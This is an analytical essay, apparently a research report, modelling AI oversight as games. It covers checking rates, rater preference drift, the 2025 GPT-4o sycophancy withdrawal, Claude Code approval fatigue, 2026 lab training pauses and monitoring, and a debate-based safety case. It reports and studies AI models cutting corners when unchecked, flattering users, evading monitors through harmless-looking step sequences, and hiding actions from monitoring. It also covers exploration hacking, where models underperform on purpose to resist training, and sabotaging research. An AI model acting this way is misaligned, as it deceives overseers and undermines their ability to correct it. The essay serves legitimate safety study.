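
Training on pooled data also makes it difficult for one user to lead. If 10,000 users contribute equally to the training data and one of them raises her checking rate by ten percentage points, the average rises by only a thousandth of a point. She does all the extra checking herself, but it has almost no effect on the next version of the model. An employer that sets the checking rate for thousands of users has more influence.

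Developers can instead train a model against simulated users. Cursor prefers real users because people are much harder to simulate than computers, and errors in the simulation carry over into training. A model trained on simulated users adapts to the simulation's checking rate, which may stay the same even when the real overseer changes hers.

Training can't respond to the overseer between releases. In the ten-week example, she could check 26% of actions on each release date and none for the rest of the ten weeks, and every release would still comply. But this works only if the model can't tell when nobody is checking. A model that has learned to comply when its context shows signs of review, and to cut corners otherwise, can respond to the lack of checking within a single session.

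An AI retrained in rounds can change its actions within minutes, faster than its overseer adapts, but the rule behind those actions changes more slowly than the overseer does, because it changes only when developers update the weights. Leslie and Collins extend their method to systems whose parts adapt at several speeds, provided that the faster parts always have a unique resting point given the slower ones. Applying the method here would mean working out the AI's actions within a session first, then the overseer's habits, and finally the weights.

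Because the weights change last, the AI could lead through its response rule. The machine in the third Washington experiment did this by changing its response rule between trials, which steered people to its own optimum. For training to have the same effect, developers would have to score the AI over a period long enough for the overseer's habits to change. If they score each action separately, the scores won't reflect how a rule affects the overseer's later checking.

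### Rules that stay fixed

Human oversight also changes at several speeds. An overseer may check more the day after she finds a defect, but hiring another reviewer can take months, and a written rule may stand for years. A slow-changing rule can help the overseer by letting her commit. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe how an inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

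The commitment may not require more checks. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If she commits to the same random schedule she would use in the simultaneous game, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes breaking the rules. Similarly, in the checking game, the overseer has to commit to a rate only just above the equilibrium rate.

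Inspections deter the model only while some remain. If a team uses up its quarterly review budget in two months and the model can detect this, nothing deters the model in the third month.

A fixed rule can also set the wrong rate. If an organisation reviews a random tenth of all changes, the AI's best response in the checking game is to always cut corners, and the overseer loses 4.6 per action. Her average loss in the retraining cycle, where she responds to what she finds, is only 1. To choose a safe rate, she needs to know the rate at which the AI stops cutting corners, and that depends on payoffs she usually can't observe.

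The overseer could learn this from the retraining cycle. The model trained while she checked 20% of actions took every shortcut, and the one trained while she checked 30% complied. If she kept checking 30%, her loss would fall to 0.30 per action, as long as later models gained no more from a shortcut than these did. She would have to keep checking at that rate even if she found no shortcuts in one model after another.

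## Raters whose feedback changes with the model they rate

The overseer in the checking game changes how often she checks, but not what she wants from the AI. Developers train language models on the judgements of raters, who compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. If raters' preferences change as they get used to a model, each release changes the data developers use to train the next one.

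*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) formalized this kind of feedback. In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The paper's central concept is the distribution map, which matches each model a developer could release with the data people would produce once that model was in use.

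A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it causes, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data it would cause. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal one to a Stackelberg equilibrium with the developer as leader.

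An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest error. A developer's model forecasts how often raters will choose the warmer of two answers. At a forecast of 50%, they choose it 70% of the time. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises that rate by 0.2 points, because the developer makes its assistant warmer and raters get used to it. A forecast of 75% is stable, because raters then choose the warmer answer 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%. Raters then choose the warmer answer only 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but their choices are more predictable and the error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as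 they are, from steering, which changes people's behavior in a way that lowers the loss.

### A taste that follows the model

Suppose raters judge a model's tone, the trait that led OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering update in 2025. The scale runs from −100 (scathing) through 0 (neutral) to 100 (gushing). While raters are using a model with tone θ, the tone they would like best is *a* + *b*θ. In each round, developers retrain the model to have that tone:

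new θ = *a* + *b*θ.

Retraining leaves a tone of *a*/(1 − *b*) unchanged, and each round multiplies the distance from that tone by *b*, so the model converges to it if *b* is between −1 and 1. Raters used to a warmer model want more warmth if *b* is positive (habituation) and less if *b* is negative (backlash). In the table, *a* is 20, so raters used to a neutral model want a slightly warm one.

| Round | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = −0.5 | *b* = −1.2 |
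|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | −4 |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 12.5 | −10 |
| 5 | 39 | 14 | 32 |
| Long run | 40 | 13 | Alternates between 100 and −100 |

When *b* is −1.2, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The tone reaches the top of the scale in round 13, and from then on every gushing release leads to a scathing one. When *b* is 1.2, the tone rises by more each round and reaches the top of the scale in round 4.

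Even when retraining converges, raters might not have chosen the result at the start, when they wanted a tone of 20. With *b* = 0.5, the stable tone is 40, which is as far from that original ideal as the neutral model they already had. With *b* = 0.75, the stable tone is 80, which is three times as far.

With *b* = 0.75, the gap between the model's tone and the tone its current users want falls from 20 to 15 after the first round, then to 11, and keeps shrinking. A developer who tracked satisfaction would see it rise with every release, so no single release would look like a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model.

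Exposure to a model can also improve raters' judgment. They might learn from a more careful model to notice errors they used to miss. The ratings would shift the same way in either case, so developers can't tell from the ratings alone whether raters have learned something or just got used to the model.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem extends the tone example to models with any number of parameters. It uses three quantities:

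- The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average amount by which one would have to move individual data points to turn one set into the other.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature that the loss has in any direction. A loss with high curvature rises steeply on both sides of its lowest point.
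- The smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β.

To see why, suppose the model changes by one unit. The data then move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss's curvature is at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance from the stable model about a thousandfold, but at 0.95 the same reduction takes about 135 rounds. In the tone example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of *b*, so the ratio is also the size of *b* and the theorem gives exactly the range from −1 to 1 for *b*.

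If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to settle no matter how weakly people react to the model. In Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample, the loss is linear, so the best model is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining alternates between the two ends forever. The AI's payoff in the checking game is also linear, which is why its retrained releases went to one extreme or the other.

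A stable model may exist even if retraining doesn't reach it. When *b* is −1.2, a tone of 9.1 is stable, but retraining from any other tone moves away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the argument for a stable model's existence to economists who asked in 1954 whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. The economists showed that some forecast always can if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

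### Smaller steps and longer memories

The theorem treats habituation and backlash alike because sensitivity measures the size of a reaction, not its direction. In practice, backlash is much easier to manage. Suppose *b* is −1.2 and developers move the model only halfway to the tone that raters want. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable tone by −0.1, so after two rounds only 1% of the original distance remains. If *b* is 1.2, smaller steps only delay the model's arrival at the top of the scale, because raters always want a tone further in the same direction.

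Keeping old ratings has a similar effect to taking smaller steps. If developers train each release on all the ratings so far, the tone for *b* = −1.2 goes from 0 to 20, 8, 8.8 and 9.0, and settles at 9.1. Keeping old ratings also slows habituation. With *b* = 0.5, the model's tone is still about 2 points below its stable value of 40 after 100 rounds.

Raters' preferences may also depend on models they used earlier. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the data move only part of the way each round towards what the current release would eventually produce. Suppose raters' preferred tone moves a tenth of the way each round, and *b* is 0.75. The stable tone is still 80, but the first release, with a tone of 20, raises the preferred tone only from 20 to 21.5. A researcher who measured the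 shift then would put *b* at 0.075 and forecast a stable tone of about 22, although the preferred tone would pass 50 after about 27 rounds.

### Several developers and one pool of raters

The same people may use and rate models from several developers. Suppose each developer's tone affects the tone raters prefer with a weight of −0.3. One developer alone converges quickly. Three developers who retrain at the same time have a combined weight of −0.9 and converge slowly. A fourth brings the combined weight to −1.2, and the swings in tone grow, even though the first three train as before.

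Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied a version with several learners in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. The learners all predict the same outcome and update by a form of multiplicative weights, and each learner's model pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, as in backlash. However much influence the learners have, play converges to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and some technical conditions hold. But for any fixed learning rate, enough total influence leads to chaos, whether it comes from one dominant learner or many small ones.

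One of their simulations has a total influence of 14, a learning rate of 0.05, and a stable point at which the model gives its first feature a weight of 0.7. Starting from a weight of 0.2, their formula gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34 in the next seven rounds. In a chaotic system, small differences between starting weights can grow into large ones, so a developer who knew the exact formula but only the approximate starting weight couldn't forecast later releases.

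Near the stable point, each round in this simulation multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2 × learning rate × (1 + influence). At a learning rate of 0.05, small errors grow once total influence exceeds about 8.5. At an influence of 14, small errors shrink only if the learning rate is below about 0.03. A learning rate that works today could therefore fail when competitors enter the market and raise total influence, which no single developer controls.

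### Stable mixtures

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when reactions are too strong for retraining to converge, finding a stable model by other methods is also hard in general. Once the ratio εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. The precision required determines how far above 1 the ratio must be.

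The result holds even for squared error and data that shift in proportion to the model's parameters, as in the tone example. With one trait, the formula *a*/(1 − *b*) gives the answer. With many traits that affect each other, the formula becomes a set of linear equations, which is still easy to solve. The problem becomes hard when each trait also has a lowest and highest possible value, because developers would then have to work out which traits end up at their limits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method that learns only from the results of retraining may need exponentially many rounds. Both results concern the worst case.

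Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by seeking a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. Developers using a mixture draw a version at random for each deployment. A mixture is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that results from deploying the mixture. Their main theorem is that, under any no-regret training rule, the mixture that gives equal weight to every version so far approaches stability, however people react.

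In one of their examples, adapted here to the tone scale, raters react abruptly to the model's tone. They want a tone of 100 whenever the model is colder than neutral, and −100 otherwise. No single tone is stable, and retraining on only the latest ratings makes the model alternate between the two extremes. This alternation isn't a stable mixture either, because a model that always stayed neutral would have been closer on average to what raters wanted. If developers instead start with a neutral model and train on all the ratings so far, the tones are 0, −100, 0, −33, 0, −20 and so on, with smaller and smaller swings. Raters still alternate between wanting 100 and −100, but in the long run no fixed tone would have had a lower average error.

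As in games, the no-regret guarantee covers only averages, so a single release can be far from what raters want. With several developers, the guarantee covers the mixture of their joint releases. For some losses, the bound on the shortfall from stability shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of releases, so halving it takes four times as many releases.

Stability also does not mean that raters are well served, because regret treats past ratings as fixed. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. For raters with memory, their theorem covers the whole sequence of releases and requires only that, in the long run, no fixed model would have fitted the ratings better on average, a condition that the drift from a neutral tone to 80 meets.

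### Do the conditions hold for language models?

The conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem are hard to meet when training language models on preferences. Developers usually begin by fitting a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater will prefer. They usually fit it with a log loss, and Farina and Perdomo point out that log losses lack the required strong convexity unless developers add a penalty. When the reward model is a neural network, the loss is generally not even convex in the model's weights.

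A penalty for moving away from a reference model can add some of the missing curvature. In the tone example, suppose developers minimize the squared error plus 0.5 × θ², which pulls the model towards a neutral tone. Retraining then converges for any *b* between −1.5 and 1.5. But the penalty also changes the stable tone, which is 7.4 instead of 9.1 when *b* = −1.2. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

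The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when developers release it. Raters who get used to a model over months violate this assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions of the theory, including one by Mandal and colleagues to reinforcement learning, in which the environment changes with the policy that acts in it. There too, retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the environment doesn't react too strongly. Retraining a language model may still converge when these conditions fail, because they aren't always necessary.

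The closest experiment is a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences between the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a reward model to them and trained the language model to score well on it. Quality improved over the rounds, but the gains diminished after the third. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Some overoptimisation remained, in that the language model still exploited errors in the reward model.

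Wolf and colleagues used a larger, fixed reward model in place of human raters, so *b* was zero in the terms of the tone example. Their results are evidence that repeated retraining can bring a model closer to fixed preferences, but not that the process would settle if the raters changed too. With human raters, the gap between the model's behavior and their preferences could close because the model learned what they wanted or because they came to prefer what it did.

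Human raters' answers do shift for reasons other than the model they rate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of short drives by a simulated vehicle that earned points. Raters could follow one of two rules, preferring either the drive that earned more points or the one with better decisions. When the researchers showed people the relevant numbers or trained them to follow one of these rules, their choices came close to following the intended rule. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some cases. In a follow-up with a new task, trained participants did not follow one of the rules, possibly because they were tired.

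These interventions were meant to change how people express their preferences without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which raters overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train a system. In the tone example, such effects change *a* rather than *b*, but habituation makes them larger. If new instructions raise *a* by 5 points, the stable tone rises by 10 points when *b* is 0.5 and by 20 when it is 0.75.

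Neither study measured how much using a model changes what raters want from the next one. Researchers could estimate this by randomly assigning some raters to a model with a tone of 0 and others to one with a tone of 20, then asking both groups to judge the same answers. The difference between the groups' average preferred tones, divided by 20, would estimate *b*. If individual preferences had a standard deviation of 20 points, they would need about 800 raters in each group to estimate *b* to within 0.1.

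Even that might be too imprecise. If the estimate were 0.75, the stable tone could be anywhere from 57 to the top of the scale. The trial would also have to be long enough, since a short one would miss most of the shift if the raters' tastes changed slowly.

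## Deployed models and the people who rate and supervise them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI has explained how users' ratings contributed to this behavior.

### An update that users liked

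OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company scores a model's responses on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

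The earlier tone scale can illustrate how harmless changes add up. Suppose the primary signal favours a tone of 20, the thumbs favour 80, and training settles on their average, weighted 4 to 1 toward the primary signal. Adding the thumbs then moves the tone from 20 to 32. Halving the primary signal's weight without adding the thumbs would leave the tone at 20, because there would be no other signal to shift it. Both changes together move it to 40.

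The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version, people seemed to like it. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

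The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and proposed an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first post on the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

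That explanation resembles the theory of shifting feedback, but OpenAI did not report whether anyone's preferences had shifted. Users may have tired of the flattery, the wider public may have included more people who disliked it, or staff may have applied a stricter standard than the A/B test did. Daily ratings from the same users before and after the update could help separate these explanations. The case shows that one update can go wrong by following users' ratings too closely, but staff overruled the ratings after a few days, so we can't tell where repeated retraining would have settled.

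### More automatic approval and more interruption

People who supervise coding agents approve or stop individual actions, which influences the agents more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, change their habits with experience. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

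According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, but according to the notes on jc-aiwiki, the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

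Anthropic attributes the shift to a gradual build-up of trust, but acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves (text reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). The approval curve also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The curve may therefore partly reflect differences between very heavy users and everyone else, rather than changes in the same people as they gain experience.

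The rise in interruptions may partly follow from the rise in automatic approval. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt. If this were the only reason for the rise, and sessions of both kinds had equally many turns, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when not. That gap is very large, so experienced users have probably also become more willing to step in. Interruption rates for each mode would show whether this is so.

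### Prompts that people stop reading

Users who keep the approval prompts on may not read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Resilient Cyber gives an earlier figure of 93%, but the two may not be comparable. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

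A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits automation complacency, the tendency to check less carefully because a system is usually right. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised how many prompts came before each dangerous command. If the vendor didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, which would exaggerate the decline. The testers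 also had no project of their own to protect, so ordinary users may be more careful.

Specialist reviewers can make similar mistakes. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that some of its reviewers dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. The reviewers may therefore have been overloaded rather than complacent, in which case reducing their workload would help more than reminding them to concentrate.

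Deskilling, or the loss of reviewing skill, is different from complacency. A complacent reviewer could spot the danger if she looked properly, but a deskilled one would miss it even when fully alert. A decline within one session is too fast to be deskilling. To test for deskilling, researchers could randomly assign people to months of either automatic approval or manual review, then show both groups a dangerous command at the start of a session, before anyone is tired. Reviewers might not notice their own loss of skill, since confidence poorly predicted success in *Looks Fine to Me*.

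### Drift or a better strategy?

Giving up individual approvals reduces safety only slightly if those approvals catch few problems. Suppose the overseer in the checking game looks at every action but, like the testers, catches only 13.6% of cut corners. The AI then gains an average of 0.864 × 2 − 0.136 × 6 = 0.91 each time it cuts a corner, so it does so at every opportunity.

Targeted checks could do much better. Suppose 80% of cut corners come with a warning sign, such as an unexpected file change, and so do 5% of compliant actions. The overseer now checks only actions with a sign, and each check is a full one. As before, the AI is indifferent when she catches a quarter of all cut corners, so she must check 0.25/0.8, or 31%, of the actions with a sign. She is indifferent when a fifth of the actions with a sign are cut corners, which happens when the AI cuts corners 1.5% of the time. In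 this equilibrium, she checks only 2% of all actions instead of 25%, and undetected corner-cutting falls from 15% to about 1.2%.

The result depends on how reliable the sign is. If it accompanied only 20% of cut corners, the AI would gain 0.4 on average from each one, even if she checked every action with a sign. Training could also make the sign less reliable, because cut corners without it would go unnoticed and score better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for long periods found ways around checks on single actions by taking steps that each looked acceptable, although the sequence did not.

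Some of the data suggest that people save their attention for decisions that matter. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. But they may reject a plan only because they want a different feature. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Human intervention helps get work done, but these figures don't show that it prevents harm.

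Other habits look more like drift, such as starting a session with permission checks switched off, which happens in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. Users who do this haven't moved their attention from single actions to warning signs unless they also watch the agent work. To find out whether this is drift, Anthropic would need to measure the share of harmful actions that users stop, broken down by experience and mode, because the interruption rate can rise while that share falls. None of these studies measured an equilibrium, so we can't tell whether automatic approval will stay at 40% or keep rising to 80%.

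### Tightening and relaxing in 2026

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by asking people to approve fewer actions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans ran by default in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

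The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so adding the testers' refusals would have raised its catch rate by just over half a percentage point. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions.

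Supervision inside the companies became stricter. The table draws on OpenAI's July post, Anthropic's August post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| When | What the company stopped | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| April (Anthropic) | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Staff fixed the flagged environments, over 10% of those in use, before reinstating them |
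| Before late July (OpenAI) | Internal access to a long-running model | Limited access under monitoring of whole sessions, later tuned to interrupt less |
| July and August (OpenAI) | Model runs with code or internet tools, then two weeks of training on models meant for release | Workload by workload, with stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| August (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training | Most resumed with real-time monitoring, but some training stayed on hold |
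| September (The Straits Times) | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | On 1 October, without internet access |

OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It came after a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Before resuming training, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape their restricted environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

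The new supervision relies heavily on machines. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. By November, the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

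*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

### Are the companies going round in a cycle?

OpenAI stopped and restarted work three times in 2026. This looks a little like the retraining cycle in the checking game, where the overseer checks less after finding little misbehavior, which leads the AI to misbehave more.

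Some evidence supports the first half of such a cycle. In July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model, and that it was tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. But nothing in the companies' statements supports the second half. The failures behind the later pauses occurred in training and evaluation, not in the internal use where OpenAI had tuned the safeguards. OpenAI says that its monitoring before August did not cover all runs with tools, and Anthropic says that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations. Such gaps in coverage can cause the same failures whether or not anyone has relaxed.

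The safeguards also did not return to their starting level, because training resumed each time with new restrictions. So far, they seem to have tightened more than cycled. The public record probably understates how much companies have relaxed their safeguards, since companies announce pauses but may never mention loosening a threshold.

"Supervision" is also too broad a category here, because in August Anthropic reduced human approval for its customers but strengthened automated checks on its own training. If both trends continue, the overseer in the checking game will increasingly be a program that checks everything. At a catch rate of 89%, the AI would lose about 5 on average each time it cut a corner, so it would do best to comply. A company that made such a check permanent would be committing to it, as a Stackelberg leader does, and would not need to randomize when it checks.

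However, the AI can also adapt to a program. Anthropic modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

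Rising capability may explain the tightening better than a cycle does. OpenAI attributed its August pause to an incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's strictest security rules apply to Astra and to other cyber-related work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI finds models harder to monitor as they become more capable. If capability is the cause, supervision should keep rising even during periods without incidents.

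Publicity is another possible motive, especially since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted. The article contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks, so the companies' actions had differed less than their public statements. Anthropic's freeze in April is harder to attribute to publicity because it came before the summer's incidents. The company also says that a later six-week delay to its pretraining was unrelated to any incident, though this is its own account of its motives.

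Regulation and political pressure may matter too. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safeguards and linked the decision to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the decision as forced. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that no one was forcing OpenAI, and that the agreements fall short of a September pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Companies can also try to shape regulation. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training, which OpenAI was already doing.

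Weekly internal records would help to separate these explanations if they included the share of actions that people and programs reviewed, the alert thresholds, the number of confirmed violations and the models in use. If there is a cycle, reviews would fall after quiet weeks even if the model stayed the same, and violations would then rise. If capability is the cause, supervision would tighten when a stronger model arrives, whether or not anyone had found a violation. If publicity is the cause, supervision would tighten after an incident becomes public, even if staff had known about it for weeks. If a new rule is the cause, several companies would change their supervision at about the same time, including those with no incidents.

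A company could test the AI's half of the cycle by randomly assigning different review rates to teams that use the same model. If violations rose where reviews were rarer, the model would be responding to supervision within its sessions. If they didn't, the model might still respond through later training. To test that, the company would have to train separate versions of the model under different review rates, then compare them under the same rate.

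## A safety argument that requires training to reach equilibrium

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute draft a safety case whose first step is the claim that training has reached an equilibrium. They present it as a sketch because parts of it rely on future research.

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent is slightly better than people at the work, so people can't check its work efficiently. The developer therefore trains it by debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One copy of the model defends an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a judge decides who wins. Reinforcement learning then rewards the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a small point, so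 the judge has to settle only that point. In the sketch, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement. The hope is that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

### Four claims in a chain

To show that the agent is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy.
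2. In every such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit during deployment, because the developer keeps training the agent on debates about its work.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. Suppose each session has 1,000 actions and sabotage requires ten bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, a session contains one bad action on average. If errors are independent, about one session in ten million contains ten or more. If errors are clustered, as they might be in deliberate sabotage, up to one session in ten could contain that many at the same average rate. At an error rate of 1%, more than half of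 sessions contain ten or more bad actions even if errors are independent.

If the first claim fails, the developer has no error rate to put into this calculation. The second claim may still be true, but it applies only to models at equilibrium. Continued training might bring the agent closer to equilibrium, but a limit on how far errors can drift is of little use without a limit on the initial error rate. The developer also can't measure the error rate directly, because people can't reliably check the answers, which is why the developer used debate.

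Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. An equilibrium must exist for models with realistic computing power, training must have settled, and the point where it settled must be an equilibrium against all other policies, including very different ones. They expect a mathematical proof of the first part, and they would accept diminishing returns from training as evidence for the second. They have only weak evidence for the third. Fast algorithms can solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but a game between language models is far too large for that. Debate is also a zero-sum game, and in such games simple learners can circle the equilibrium indefinitely without reaching it.

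### Strategies that a model never tries

Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training can't reinforce them. They admit that this ranking is mostly a hunch. For example, a debater might avoid a strong counterargument because it would reveal something the debater is hiding from people. If the debater uses that counterargument once in a million debates, a training run of 100,000 debates has a 90% chance of never including it.

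Rewards level off when a model is exploration hacking, just as they would at equilibrium, so diminishing returns can't be used to tell the two apart. The overseer in the earlier shutdown example also never tried a move that would have left her better off, but only because she had a false belief about it. A model that is exploration hacking may know what it is giving up, in which case better information wouldn't change its behaviour.

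In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively. These models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Current frontier models can also reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. These results show that exploration hacking is a possible failure in capable models, but not that any model has done it unprompted in ordinary training.

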